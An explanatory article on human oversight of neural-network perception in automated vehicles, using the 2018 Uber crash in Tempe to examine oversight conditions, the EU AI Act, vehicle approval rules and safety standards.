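# Human oversight of learned perception modules in automated driving

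## What a learned perception module does and who can oversee it

The learned perception module is the part of an automated driving system that continuously describes the vehicle's surroundings, including where the lane goes, what objects are nearby and where they are heading. It uses neural networks to turn data from cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light) into a list of objects and road features. The networks' behaviour comes from training on labelled examples rather than from rules that a programmer wrote. The rest of the driving software uses the list to steer and brake.

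Errors in the list can kill people, so lawmakers and ethics bodies ask for human oversight of such systems, meaning that people can understand, monitor, correct, restrict or stop them. In road traffic, the term covers very different activities. A driver ready to brake exercises oversight, as does an engineer who retrains a network after a near miss or an official who withdraws a testing permit. They see different information, have different amounts of time to act and can change different parts of the system.

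### Driver assistance and automated driving

SAE International, an engineering standards body, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5. For oversight, the important boundary is between Levels 2 and 3. At Levels 1 and 2, known as driver assistance, the system steers, controls speed or does both while a human driver supervises it at all times. From Level 3 upward, the system performs the whole driving task while it is active, including watching the road, and counts as an automated driving system (ADS). A Level 3 system may still ask a person in the vehicle to take over. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC) describes a Level 4 vehicle as one that drives without human intervention under certain conditions, such as on a given type of road. A Level 5 vehicle is not limited to such conditions.

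Engineers call those conditions the operational design domain (ODD): the roads, speeds, weather and other circumstances in which a system should operate. When an ADS cannot continue, because a sensor has failed or the vehicle is about to leave its ODD, the fallback is to bring the vehicle to a minimal risk condition (MRC), a stable state in which it is usually stopped. At Level 4 the system must do this without help. It can do so only if it detects that something is wrong, and many perception errors produce no sign that it could detect.

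A single car can have both kinds of system. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had converted into a test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car had Volvo's own driver assistance, which included functions for avoiding pedestrians, and Uber's experimental ADS. Volvo's functions switched off whenever the ADS was in use. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents, published a second-by-second record of what the vehicle's software had detected.

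Uber's operational design domain (ODD) for testing covered mapped routes on urban and rural roads, at up to 45 mph, except in heavy rain or snow. The software would not engage away from a mapped route, but the operator, the employee who sat at the wheel to supervise, had to judge the weather.

### From camera frame to driving decision

Fernández Llorca, Hamon and colleagues (2024), in *Testing autonomous vehicles and AI*, divide the work of an automated vehicle into layers. Localisation places the vehicle on a map, perception interprets the scene and predicts how others will move, planning chooses a path and speed, and control operates the steering and brakes. They find that AI is predominant in the first three layers and less so in control.

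A camera frame enters this chain as a grid of numbers giving the colour and brightness of each pixel, with no objects identified yet. Lidar adds the distance and shape that a flat image lacks, and radar adds distance and speed. Uber's vehicle had one lidar unit on the roof, eight radars and eleven cameras.

Next, a detection network processes the frame and outputs a set of boxes, each with a position, a size, a class and a confidence score between 0 and 1. For example, it might output a box 40 pixels wide and 110 pixels high, with the class "pedestrian" and a score of 0.83. Detections with that score are not necessarily right 83 per cent of the time. Engineers call the match between scores and actual accuracy calibration. They also choose a threshold, and the software discards any box that scores below it. Raising the threshold removes more false detections but also discards more boxes around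 real people.

Many detectors assign an object's class in the same pass as its bounding box. Uber's system had classes for vehicles, pedestrians and bicyclists, and an "other" class for unknown objects.

Tracking then links successive detections of an object into a history, from which the software can work out the object's speed and heading. Prediction uses this history and the object's class to estimate where it will go. In Uber's system, the class supplied a "goal", so the software generally expected an object labelled "vehicle" in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. Planning then looks for a path that stays clear of all the predicted paths. Because each stage uses the output of the previous one, a wrong label can lead to a wrong manoeuvre several seconds later.

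### How perception goes wrong

A perception module can make five basic errors. A missed object is a real object that the module does not detect. A false object is a detection where the road is empty, which can make a car brake for no reason. A wrong class is a mislabeled object, such as a cyclist labeled as a car. A wrong position puts an object at the wrong distance or in the wrong lane. An unstable track is one in which the object drops out and reappears, or its label keeps changing, so the software cannot build up a usable history.

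In the Tempe crash, the perception system misclassified the woman and failed to track her stably. Radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres away, and the system labelled her a vehicle. The label changed to "other" at 5.2 seconds and back to "vehicle" at 4.2 seconds, then switched between the two several times over the next second and a half. At 2.6 seconds it became "bicycle", and the NTSB's timeline does not show the label "pedestrian" at any point.

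These changes were so harmful because the software ignored an object's earlier positions in predicting its path whenever the object's class changed. Without that history, it treated the object as stationary. Once a class had stayed the same for a moment, the software predicted that the object would travel along the neighbouring lane. As a result, the system had data on the woman for more than five seconds but did not predict that she would be in the car's path until 1.5 seconds before impact.

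The software detected an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then held back the brakes for one second. Uber had added this pause, which it called action suppression, because it was concerned that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The operator received no alert when the pause began. When it ended, the car was 0.2 seconds and less than four metres from impact, and the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision. The system began to slow the car gently and sounded an alert. Uber later changed the software to keep an object's history when its classification changes, and to brake hard even when braking can only make a collision less severe.

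Every component was running and the ADS reported no sensor or system failure during the trip, but its output was wrong. An error that raises no alarm anywhere in the system is an undetected perception error. This is the hardest kind to oversee because nothing prompts a person to look.

Whether it is worse to miss an object or to detect a false one depends on who else is watching the road. *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI* (Borg, Bronson and colleagues, 2021) studies SMIRK, a research prototype that brakes for pedestrians in a car with a human driver. When its radar finds an object less than four seconds from collision, SMIRK passes a camera image to a detection network and brakes if the network detects a pedestrian. In its hazard analysis, the team ranked false detections as worse than missed ones, because the driver can brake for a pedestrian SMIRK misses, while an unnecessary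 emergency stop may cause a rear-end crash. This reasoning is sound for driver assistance, but Uber's one-second pause relied on a similar backup in a car that did all the driving and left its operator with little to do except watch.

### Why the module learns from examples

A programmer might first define a pedestrian as an upright figure on two legs, between one and two metres tall, moving at walking pace. This definition excludes a wheelchair user, a crouching child and a man half hidden by a parked van, but includes a shop mannequin. Every correction creates new exceptions. Even if the definition were perfect, someone would still have to translate it into patterns of pixels, and nobody knows how to do that by hand.

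Developers therefore collect images, have people mark the pedestrians in them, and adjust the network's parameters until its outputs match the marks. ISO 26262, the main standard for the functional safety of vehicle electronics, prescribes code reviews and thorough tests of the code. Borg and colleagues point out that neither shows how a trained network will behave, because nobody coded that behaviour explicitly.

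The training examples in effect become the specification, and they are always incomplete. According to the International Transport Forum's *AI, Machine Learning and Regulation* (2025), it is nearly impossible to assemble a dataset that covers every situation a vehicle will meet. Track tests are incomplete too, because they use standardised dummies. Fernández Llorca and colleagues warn that a manufacturer could tune a system to react to those dummies and the system could still fail with real pedestrians, whose clothing and appearance vary.

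The software around the network still contains hand-written rules, and these have gaps too. Fortune (2019) quotes the NTSB's finding that Uber's "system design did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". More precisely, the software assigned pedestrians a goal only when they were near a crosswalk. It could still predict a midblock crossing from a person's measured speed, but only if it had continuously classified that person as a pedestrian, which it never did in the Tempe crash.

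### Modular and end-to-end systems

Uber's system was modular, with separate components that passed each other results a person could log and read. In an end-to-end system, one trained model maps sensor data to driving decisions. Fernández Llorca and colleagues report that such approaches are becoming predominant in planning. They are appealing after Tempe because training can shape the whole chain at once, and no hand-written rule about classes and goals discards information partway through.

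The NTSB could reconstruct the crash because the software had recorded a class and a predicted path for each moment. An end-to-end model is harder to oversee in one respect, because it need not produce a list of objects. Developers can have it output one as a by-product, but they must then show that the list reflects what actually determined the steering and braking. The International Transport Forum describes a wider trade-off, in which the learning algorithms that perform best tend to be the hardest to explain.

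### Who can oversee the module, and how fast

People oversee a perception module through alarms, samples and the vehicle's visible behavior, rather than by checking every frame. The Tempe vehicle spent about 39 minutes on public roads that evening. At an assumed ten frames a second, its eleven cameras would have produced more than 250,000 images in that time.

| Overseer | Time scale | What reaches this person | What this person can change |
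|---|---|---|---|
| Driver or test operator | Seconds | The view of the road, the car's motion, alerts | Steering and braking; switching the system off |
| Remote assistant | Seconds to minutes | Images and messages from a vehicle that needs help | Information or advice to the ADS, which goes on driving |
| Engineer | Days to months | Logs, recorded video, incident reports | Training data, networks, thresholds, the ODD |
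| Regulator | Weeks to years | Company reports, investigations, crash data | Permits, recalls, rules |

The operator at Tempe had at most 5.6 seconds between first detection and impact. Engineers have longer, but they see only some of the data. Uber's staff regularly reviewed segments of the recorded video as part of development. Borg and colleagues describe a planned version of SMIRK that would upload its images, radar data and outputs for engineers to analyse afterwards. Engineers would find missed pedestrians by comparing SMIRK's output with the driver's own braking or with collisions. Unnecessary braking is harder to find in the data, and the team concluded that the driver would have to report it, for instance by pressing a feedback button.

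Public authorities took far longer. The NTSB issued its report on 19 November 2019, twenty months after the crash. On 11 December, it sent the resulting recommendations to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator (NTSB, 2019). NHTSA replied on 6 March 2020, almost two years after the woman's death (NHTSA, 2020). Oversight this slow cannot address a particular error, but it can change the terms on which every company tests. One recommendation was to require developers to submit a safety self-assessment, which was then voluntary.

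### In the loop, on the loop, in command

The European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019) name three approaches to human oversight. As Borg and colleagues define them, human-in-the-loop means that a person can intervene in every decision cycle of the system. Human-on-the-loop means that people intervene during design and by monitoring the system. Human-in-command means broad oversight, including the ability to deactivate the system. *Human oversight of AI systems*, from the legal publication In Principle, describes human-in-command as high-level supervision and a say in when to use the system.

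In-the-loop oversight of perception is not feasible because a decision cycle lasts a fraction of a second. The driver of a Level 2 car is in the loop for driving but never approves a detection. Although SMIRK is driver assistance, Borg and colleagues class it as on-the-loop because it needs no approval and nobody can abort one of its decisions midway. They conclude that the developers need training in how to exercise oversight. In-command oversight requires no knowledge of individual frames. A company can exercise it by grounding a fleet or barring its vehicles from driving at night, and a regulator can do so by suspending a permit.

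*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) defines oversight as the supervision of a system by at least one person, typically with authority to influence its operation or effects, and excludes engineering decisions. For learned perception, a wider definition that includes those decisions is more helpful, because a driver can correct the car's path but only engineers can change what the network recognises.

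### Four conditions for effective oversight

Assigning a person to supervise does not by itself reduce risk. Sterz and colleagues, who see reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight, argue that a supervisor is effective only if four conditions hold.

Causal power means that the person can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A person lacks it if the stop button does not work, or if it works but there is no time to press it. The Tempe operator could disengage the ADS by braking, steering, accelerating or pushing down a red knob. A full stop from 44 mph would have taken about two seconds and a little over 20 metres, based on the police estimate of the car's braking ability on that road. She had causal power for most of the approach, but practically none by the time the alert sounded.

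Epistemic access is sufficient knowledge of the situation, including which action would avert the harm. The operator could have learned some of this by looking through the windscreen. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would likely have had time to avoid the crash or lessen its impact, as quoted in Bus & Motorcoach News, a trade publication. But the system did not show her that its labels were changing or that it was holding back the brakes. Someone supervising a perception module from the driver's seat mostly sees the road, and learns of an error when the car fails to slow down.

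The third condition, self-control, holds when a person can decide on any available course of action and carry it through. Sterz and colleagues give the example of overseeing a fleet of autonomous vehicles, which becomes ineffective if the work is so dull that a normal person's mind cannot help wandering. Lack of sleep has the same effect.

A person has fitting intentions if they want to reduce the risk, with due regard to other interests. A fleet manager who decides whether to ground vehicles after a near miss, but is also responsible for the number of trips completed, has a reason to keep vehicles running when they should be grounded. Sterz and colleagues call this a role conflict.

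In real cases the conditions are hard to separate. The Tempe operator was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds before the crash until about one second before it. Sterz and colleagues note that long experience of a reliable system can breed "learned carelessness", which can be read as a failure of self-control or as a drift in intentions, so her lapse may not be simply a case of unfitting intentions. The NTSB also held Uber responsible. The company had cut the crew from two operators to one and rarely used its means of checking operators' behaviour afterwards.

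Sterz and colleagues deliberately set no threshold for words such as "sufficient" and "fitting" in their definitions, because effectiveness comes in degrees and how much is enough depends on the setting. They also hold that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for reducing the risk. A company therefore cannot make someone responsible for perception errors merely by calling them a supervisor. If the supervisor cannot see the errors, or sees them too late for any action to help, the responsibility lies with whoever had the knowledge and power to act earlier.

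## How the trustworthiness requirements are organised

The three approaches to oversight (in the loop, on the loop and in command) come from the ethics guidelines that the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI published in 2019. The Commission had appointed the group's 52 experts from academia, industry and civil society a year earlier. The experts started from four principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explainability. From these they derived seven requirements for trustworthy AI, one of which includes human oversight.

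The guidelines are not legally binding. EU lawmakers later wrote some of the requirements into the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, but exempted cars from most of it and left them to vehicle approval law. Engineering standards supply much of the detail. A manufacturer has to consult all of these to find out what it must show about a pedestrian detector.

### The seven requirements

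- **Human agency and oversight.** People can make informed decisions about the system and can intervene in what it does.
- **Technical robustness and safety.** The system is accurate and reliable, resists attack and has a fallback when something fails.
- **Privacy and data governance.** The developer protects personal data and controls the quality of its data and who has access to it.
- **Transparency.** Engineers can trace an output back to its causes and explain it, and users know the system's limits.
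- **Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness.** The system serves everyone equally well. A detector that misses wheelchair users more often than other pedestrians does not.
- **Societal and environmental well-being.** The developer considers effects on jobs, the environment and society at large.
- **Accountability.** Outsiders can audit the system, and someone answers for the harm it causes.

In 2020 the group turned the requirements into a set of checklists, the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI. A development team answers the questions to assess its own system.

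The requirements can conflict. Recorded video of pedestrians helps an engineer trace why a network missed one of them, but it stores the faces of people who never agreed to be recorded. In *Trustworthy Autonomous Vehicles*, Fernández Llorca and Gómez (2021) recommend that developers acknowledge such trade-offs openly and evaluate the risk they pose to the ethical principles.

### How well the requirements fit vehicles

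Fernández Llorca and Gómez, writing for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, believed theirs was the first attempt to translate all seven requirements to automated vehicles. They reviewed the research on each criterion in the assessment list and rated the criterion as critical in the short term, important in the medium term or a matter of long-term impact.

The trustworthiness requirements are assessed for the car as a whole, rather than separately for each AI layer, such as localisation or scene understanding. This was chosen as the most practical way to cover all the criteria, with the acknowledged drawback that separate assessments would capture more of the differences between layers. Assessing the whole car can hide faults in perception, because a car can behave well in every test even if its camera network misses a certain kind of pedestrian, as long as radar or a cautious planner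 compensates in those tests.

Safety was among the better-developed areas. Fernández Llorca and Gómez saw important progress in test procedures that combine simulation, test tracks and public roads, and they described the interface between a car and the person inside it as a well-known research topic. Much less work existed on how a car should communicate with people outside it. Tracing a trained component's behaviour back to its data was still an open research problem, and continuous logging required more bandwidth and storage than existing methods could handle. They also called for further work on whether detection systems discriminate by sex, age or skin tone. Forecasts of the social and environmental effects rested on uncertain assumptions.

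Even in the better-developed area, existing safety tests lacked scenarios for assessing human oversight, transparency or fairness, according to the Joint Research Centre's *Artificial Intelligence in Autonomous Vehicles* (2022), a short policy brief on the same research. Testing whether a car stopped for a dummy on a track, for example, could not show whether a person supervising the car would have noticed that it was not going to stop.

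In 2021 Fernández Llorca and Gómez placed Level 4 systems between 4 and 7 on a nine-point scale of technological readiness, a rating that is now dated because driverless taxis have since entered commercial service. The difficulty they found with oversight remains, because it follows from the purpose of automation. They classed the driver at Levels 1 and 2 as in the loop, the backup driver at Level 3 as on the loop, and the passenger at Levels 4 and 5 as out of the loop.

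If the passenger is out of the loop, somebody else has to provide oversight. Fernández Llorca and Gómez cite other researchers' suggestion that people outside the car partly fill this role, since a pedestrian who steps into the road makes the car brake or swerve. This stretches the idea of oversight too far, because pedestrians have that influence only if the perception module detects them. They lose it when the module fails to detect them, which is when it needs correcting.

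The expert group's own guidelines offer a better answer, which is that the less oversight a person can exercise over a system, the more extensive the testing and the stricter the governance it needs. On this view, the engineers and authorities who decide whether a car may drive at all must provide more of the oversight. Fernández Llorca and Gómez left open whether the criteria should apply as stringently to test vehicles, such as the car that killed the woman in Tempe.

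### Trying the list on a braking function

Borg and colleagues worked through the assessment list for SMIRK, their prototype that brakes for pedestrians. Since SMIRK has no real manufacturer, they invented a supplier, "Company X", and described what it would do to address each question. Two of the eight authors drafted the answers, two more revised them with ethics in mind, and the four from industry then checked the answers.

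Most of the list applied. The team set aside questions about people forming unhealthy relationships with a system or mistaking it for a human, because SMIRK does not communicate with the driver. They left accessibility to the carmaker, which designs the dashboard. They dropped the whole requirement on societal and environmental well-being as too broad for the supplier of one component. They also dropped a question on redress, reasoning that the driver remains ultimately responsible in a car with driver assistance.

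The answers on oversight depended less on the neural network than on the product around it. The team planned four versions of SMIRK. The two simplest have no network connection, so Company X could not learn about unintended behaviour on the road. The two connected versions keep the records engineers need to detect it. A company could therefore sell the same detector with or without a way for its engineers to oversee it.

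Borg and colleagues concluded that SMIRK could comply and that appropriate safety and security certification would be enough. They also criticised the list for reading as if the product were already finished, for accountability questions that largely repeat those on safety and transparency, and for having developers define fairness without offering any definitions to choose from. They recommended separate versions of the list for each stage of development and for each industry.

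Their optimism is only partly justified, because Company X is imaginary and its answers are promises. It says it trains its staff, hires independent testers and consults groups representing elderly people and wheelchair users, but it never has to do any of this. The exercise shows that a supplier can understand the questions and write plausible answers to them, although a company could do both and still sell a poor detector.

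### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act turns several of the requirements into legal duties for "high-risk" systems. Four of its articles matter most for perception.

Article 10 covers data governance. It requires the provider (the company that develops the system or has it developed) to use training, validation and testing data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose.

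Article 13 covers transparency. The provider must give the deployer, the organisation using the system, enough information to interpret its output and use it appropriately. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (2026) breaks the articles into individual requirements and counts 16 in Article 13. One is a duty to disclose foreseeable circumstances in which the system may pose a risk, which for a pedestrian detector might include low sun.

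Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) notes that a provider must maintain these throughout the system's life. The Act sets no numerical threshold for accuracy, so the developer has to choose a measure and a threshold and defend both.

Article 14 covers human oversight, and Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, reprint it in full. Its aim is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, especially those that remain after the provider has met the other requirements. The provider can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to take, or do both. The people who oversee the system must be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to do five things:

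- understand its capacities and limits, and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system so that it comes to a halt in a safe state.

A driver can do some of these much more easily than others. The driver can override the system with the pedals and steering wheel, but interpreting its output is harder because the driver rarely sees it. A stop button is not enough either, because a car that halts in the fast lane of a motorway is not in a safe state. Engineers therefore design minimal risk conditions.

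*Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) interprets Article 14 as requiring that a person be able to override the system, not that one be present. That reading allows driverless cars with a remote stop function. It also leaves open whether the person must be able to override the system in time to make a difference, since the Tempe operator could still override the car when it was too late.

The Act's oversight requirements are also written for professionals. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to competent, trained people with the necessary authority. A taxi company can do this, but someone driving the family car is not a deployer, because the Act's definition excludes personal, non-professional use.

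### Why these duties do not bind cars directly

Annex I of the Act lists EU product laws in two sections. The high-risk requirements apply directly to products under Section A, such as toys. Section B consists largely of transport law, including Regulation (EU) 2018/858 on vehicle approval and Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, the General Safety Regulation. Article 2(2) exempts AI systems in Section B products from most of the Act.

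The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act but kept the exception. It entered into force on 27 July 2026. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), only Article 6(1), a new Article 60a and Articles 102 to 112 now apply to high-risk AI in these products. Article 6(1) sets out when a product's AI counts as high-risk. Articles 57 to 59, on supervised test environments called regulatory sandboxes, apply only to the extent that vehicle law has incorporated the high-risk requirements.

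Articles 107 and 109 link the Act to cars by adding a sentence to each of the two vehicle regulations. When the Commission adopts further rules under those regulations for AI that serves as a safety component, it must take the high-risk requirements "into account". This duty falls on the Commission, so a carmaker does not break the AI Act by training a detector on unrepresentative data. The Commission could also consider Article 14 and decide that existing vehicle rules already achieve enough.

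Legal scholar Nynke Vellinga finds this unsatisfactory. *Trustworthy AI on the Road* (Vellinga, 2026), a chapter based on the Commission's original 2021 proposal, compares the requirements with the law that already covered cars. Vehicle approval and cybersecurity rules supported robustness, and data protection law supported privacy. Transparency towards users and human oversight had much weaker support, so cars could be held to a lower standard than other high-risk systems, even though the public encounters cars every day. Vellinga suggests that national law can close the gap if the EU does not. Germany already requires a "technical supervision" role for automated vehicles.

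There is a reasonable case for the exception. *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* points out that the AI Act lets most providers assess their own conformity, whereas an authority must approve a type of car before anyone can sell it in the EU. Applying both laws in full would also give the manufacturer overlapping paperwork for the same components. But this defence holds only if the approval authority examines what Articles 10 to 15 cover, and Vellinga objects that the vehicle rules gave it little to examine on oversight and transparency.

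Three other changes in the Omnibus affect perception. The first is to the definition of a safety component, which now covers any component whose intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or whose failure would endanger them. A pedestrian detector that feeds the brakes clearly qualifies. AI used only for convenience, such as a network that suggests music, does not qualify unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

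The Omnibus also replaced Article 10(5), which had let providers of high-risk systems process sensitive personal data to find and correct bias, with a broader permission in a new Article 4a. A company may need such data to check whether its detector misses people of some ethnic groups more often than others. On a literal reading of Article 2(2), however, Article 4a is not among the provisions that apply to high-risk AI in cars, so carmakers would have to find their legal basis in data protection law.

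The high-risk duties for products under Annex I now start on 2 August 2028. The European Union says the amendments were needed partly because technical standards arrived late, and the amended Act requires the Commission to request new ones without undue delay. The new standards may also cover the related requirements in the Annex I product laws, which could eventually give carmakers and other AI providers some shared methods.

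### What European vehicle rules ask for

Type approval means that an authority in one EU country examines a vehicle type and, if it passes, the manufacturer can sell it throughout the Union. Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426 sets out how this works for the ADS of fully automated vehicles, which drive without driver supervision. Its Annex II lists what the system must be able to do, and Annex III describes how authorities must assess it.

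Track tests cover only a small part of what a car will meet, so the assessment also relies on three other kinds of evidence. The manufacturer presents a safety case, which is an argument, supported by analysis and test results, that the system is safe enough for its ODD. An auditor examines the manufacturer's safety management system, which consists of the procedures, responsibilities and records used to find and control risks. After approval, the manufacturer carries out in-service monitoring by collecting safety data from cars on the road and reporting on it.

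Until this year the EU allowed such vehicles only in small series, with at most 1,500 registrations of each type per year. In March 2026, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) lifted this limit for cars with automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself and comes back on request, and added technical requirements for the function.

These requirements show how vehicle law deals with perception. The car may go no faster than 30 km/h and must avoid every collision with road users or obstacles in its path. Testers place an object in eight kinds of position, for example behind a curve, in a parking space or just past the top of a downward ramp, and the car must stop before reaching it. The provisions cover only what the car does and set no requirements for training data, confidence scores or the networks that recognise the object.

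The regulation defines the "smallest relevant object" as the smallest vulnerable road user that the parking function can detect and react to, and the manufacturer specifies it. An authority may therefore find that a car stops reliably for everything its maker says it can detect, even though a toddler sitting on the ground is smaller than the object in the test. An authority that notices this problem has some leverage, since it sets the pass and fail criteria and can ask for additional scenarios within the ODD.

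For oversight, testers must show that a person can override or switch off the parking function from both inside and outside the car. The operating manual must define every role needed for safe operation, name the people responsible and set out what they should do in unexpected incidents. These requirements are more concrete than Article 14, but also narrower. Meeting them shows that the stop control works, but not whether anyone will realise in time that they should use it.

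The omission of AI is consistent with the General Safety Regulation's commitment to "technological neutrality", which Fernández Llorca and Gómez quote. Under this principle, rules should specify results and leave the choice of technology to manufacturers. The Joint Research Centre nevertheless expected later vehicle rules to follow the AI Act. The recitals of the 2026 amendment do not mention the Act, but this is weak evidence against that expectation because the Commission adopted the amendment in March, five months before the Act's general date of application.

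### The UN rules, and the American and British approaches

Governments agree on common vehicle rules at the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a body of the UN Economic Commission for Europe. In June 2026 the forum adopted two texts on automated driving systems, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Like the EU rules, both combine a safety case, an audited safety management system and in-service monitoring.

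There are two texts because there are two treaties. Members of the 1958 Agreement, including the EU, the United Kingdom and Japan, approve vehicles before sale and recognise one another's approvals. The United States and China belong only to the 1998 Agreement. Countries that vote for a global technical regulation under that treaty promise to put it through their own law-making process, but the treaty doesn't require any member to recognise foreign approvals.

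Regulation 185 was not yet in force in early October 2026. Members of the 1958 Agreement have six months to object after the UN notifies them, and the regulation fails if more than a fifth do. It was adopted in June, so this period cannot end before December. Until then, manufacturers cannot obtain approval under the regulation.

The United States relies on self-certification, so manufacturers declare that their vehicles meet the federal safety standards and need no prior approval. NHTSA acts afterwards through crash reporting, investigations and recalls, while some states require permits for driverless vehicles. American regulators therefore tend to learn about perception problems from events on the road, whereas European regulators can ask for the safety argument in advance.

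Britain has chosen prior authorisation and puts more weight on naming a responsible company. Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, each authorised self-driving vehicle must have a company that answers for how it drives. The safety principles used for authorisation must aim for these vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The government plans to have the whole scheme working in the second half of 2027.

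### Four standards for four kinds of failure

Laws give little guidance on how to analyse a detector, so engineers turn to standards. Four of them overlap in places, but each deals with a different way a car can be unsafe. The Tempe crash helps illustrate the differences between them.

ISO 26262 deals with faults, such as a dead camera or a processor that returns corrupted values. Engineers use it to work out how serious the consequences could be and what protection the system needs. They rate each hazard by the severity of possible harm, how often people face the situation and how well a driver could control it.

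In the Tempe crash, every component worked as designed, but the design could not cope with a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. ISO 21448 covers such cases, called failures of the "safety of the intended functionality". Engineers look for situations where a fully working system is still not good enough, and for ways people may foreseeably misuse it.

When a network is not good enough, the cause is often its training. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends the two older standards to AI in road vehicles and covers how a model's data is chosen and how the model is trained and later monitored. An engineer applying it to the Uber car would want to know how many training images showed people with bicycles away from crossings. ISO/PAS 8800 is a publicly available specification (PAS), which ISO can issue faster and with less agreement than a full standard.

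UL 4600 covers the whole safety case and sets no minimum performance level. It lists many topics that a developer must either address or justify leaving out, so that an assessor can find gaps in the argument. For example, Uber's safety argument relied on an operator to brake when the software did not, and an assessor could have asked for evidence that one person, alone in the car for hours, would do so.

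Borg and colleagues planned to combine these tools for SMIRK before ISO/PAS 8800 existed. They judged that they could answer the remaining general safety questions in the expert group's list by certifying to ISO 26262 and ISO 21448, perhaps with UL 4600 as a checklist. Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues (2024), in *AI Safety Assurance for Automated Vehicles*, were less confident. They found that automotive standards lagged behind general AI standards in recognising how far a system's behaviour depends on data and how much it can change over its life. Their survey appeared a month before ISO/PAS 8800, whose text addresses both points. Their more basic complaint was that current methods cannot yet deal with the difficulties inherent in AI, which a new standard does not solve.

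The table sets each requirement beside its nearest counterparts. The match is approximate, because lawmakers and engineers drew up these texts separately.

| Requirement | AI Act article | Vehicle rule | Standard | Evidence asked for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data governance | 10 | Covered only indirectly, through the safety management system | ISO/PAS 8800 | Records of where data came from, who labelled them and what is missing |
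| Robustness and safety | 15 | Performance requirements and test scenarios | ISO 26262, ISO 21448 | Hazard analysis; results from simulation, track and road |
| Transparency | 13 | Documents for the authority; operating manual | ISO/PAS 8800, UL 4600 | Known limits, ODD description, traceable logs |
| Human oversight | 14 | Override and switch-off tests; named roles | UL 4600, in part | A working control; instructions and training |
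| Accountability | 11, 12 and 17 | Audit of the safety management system; in-service monitoring | UL 4600 | Safety case, audit findings, incident reports |

The human oversight row is the weakest. The evidence in its last column shows that someone has the means to intervene, but a manufacturer can produce all of it without measuring how well people intervene.

### Regulating the process instead of the product

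A Dutch proposal of October 2026 would add a requirement for an AI management system. The authority would examine how a company develops and maintains its AI, instead of testing the finished networks. For a perception module, it would examine, for example, who selects the training data, who approves a retrained network and what happens when a car reports a missed pedestrian.

The main argument for this approach is that networks change. Ullrich and colleagues explain that fine-tuning a model alters its internal parameters, so earlier proofs about its behaviour no longer hold. Borg and colleagues cite an old rule of thumb in machine learning, "changing anything changes everything", because new training images meant to fix one error can cause others elsewhere. If a company updates its detector every few months, the version that an authority tested and approved is soon replaced, while the procedure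 for making and checking updates stays in place for longer.

An audit can also examine how engineers chose images, wrote labelling instructions and set thresholds. These decisions shape what a network recognises, but a tester cannot learn about them by watching a car brake for a dummy on a track.

A good procedure can still produce a bad detector. Uber's staff regularly reviewed recorded video, yet the company put a car on the road whose software assigned a goal to pedestrians only when they were near a crosswalk. Auditors mainly see documents, and people who know which documents an auditor wants will write them. Langer and colleagues warn of a similar problem in audits of human oversight, where a company can justify almost any arrangement in hindsight as the best possible.

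A separate AI management system would partly overlap with EU rules, which already require an audited safety management system. Regulation 2026/481 extends that system through the supply chain by requiring the manufacturer to make arrangements with every organisation involved in developing, making or deploying the ADS, including suppliers where relevant. Much AI development would already fall under these requirements. A separate system is worth having if it covers what general safety audits tend to miss, such as gaps in data or the approval of retrained models, but otherwise it duplicates paperwork.

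On balance, the proposal makes sense as an addition to product tests, but replacing them would be a mistake. The authority could combine the two by keeping a set of difficult recorded scenes that the manufacturer has never seen and requiring every retrained network to handle them before it reaches customers' cars. This would give auditors a result to check against.

### Testing whether oversight works

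Article 14 requires that people can oversee a system "effectively", but there is no agreed method for checking whether they can. Langer and colleagues describe two possibilities at opposite ends of a range.

The simplest approach is a checklist, with which an auditor confirms that the overseer has received training, knows about automation bias and has a stop button. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) contains an example from recruitment, with questions about who is responsible for oversight, whether that person has the training to recognise the risks, and which oversight measure applies to each risk. The last question is useful for carmakers because relying on the driver to brake is a poor measure against a risk that the driver cannot see coming.

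Most existing methods resemble this. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) matches the Act's requirements with ways of verifying them, and sorts these into tests and controls, which concern whether a safeguard is in place. For human oversight it lists manual override, supervisory control, organisational governance and audit trails, all classed as controls. Uber's test car would have done well on manual override, since its operator had several ways to disengage the system.

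The most resource-intensive way to assess oversight is an experiment in which participants supervise the system for a set time and researchers record whether they detect its errors, intervene when they should and leave it alone when it is right. Langer and colleagues see the main advantage of this approach as the evidence it provides of how effective the oversight is. However, it requires psychologists and specialists in human-computer interaction, its results may not apply in other settings, and it is still undecided whether the experiment must be repeated after a software update.

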